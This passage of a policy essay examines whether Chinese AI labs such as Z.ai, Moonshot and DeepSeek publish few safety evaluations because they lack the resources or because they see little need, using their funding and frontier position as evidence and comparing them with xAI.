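A lab that sees little need for safety testing and a lab that can't afford it will both publish no results, but different changes should lead them to test more. A lab held back by cost should test more when it gets money, chips or free outside help, wherever its models rank, while a lab that thinks its models are harmless should do so when they catch up with the frontier, even if its budget stays the same.

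Z.ai's record can't separate the two explanations, because it raised new capital and approached the frontier in the same year. Moonshot's record is more useful. In July it was so short of computing power that it stopped taking new subscriptions. By October it had evaluated a version of K3.1 Pro with its cyber restrictions and a similar version without them, which probably required extra training as well as extra tests. It may have gained resources in those three months, but it still did not have plenty of chips, so a change in what it thought necessary seems the better explanation.

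Z.ai's unpublished 2025 plan also suggests that the company saw little need. It had already paid to write the plan, and said it kept the plan private because of the level its models had reached.

Being behind the frontier explains less about how much American labs test, because a lab at the frontier can still decide that testing matters little. At its release in July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, level with OpenAI's o3 at 147.3. xAI still got a D- for risk assessment the following year.

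Some Chinese labs may see little need for safety testing for reasons unrelated to being behind the frontier. Graylin and colleagues expect proposals about AI escaping human control to gain little support in China. A lab that doubts this danger exists would not start testing for it on reaching the frontier. It might still test whether its models can help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons, since it can worry about those risks without believing that a model could act against its users.

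In the coming year, biological evaluations will offer the clearest evidence of whether Chinese labs test less because they see little need or because they lack the means. These evaluations need specialists whom Chinese software companies mostly lack, and no Chinese rule requires the evaluations. If Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai begins to publish them as its models reach the level that OpenAI rated "High", without new funding or a new legal duty, it probably published none before because it saw little need. If a lab at that level invites outsiders to run the tests before release but still runs none itself, lack of means becomes a more likely explanation.
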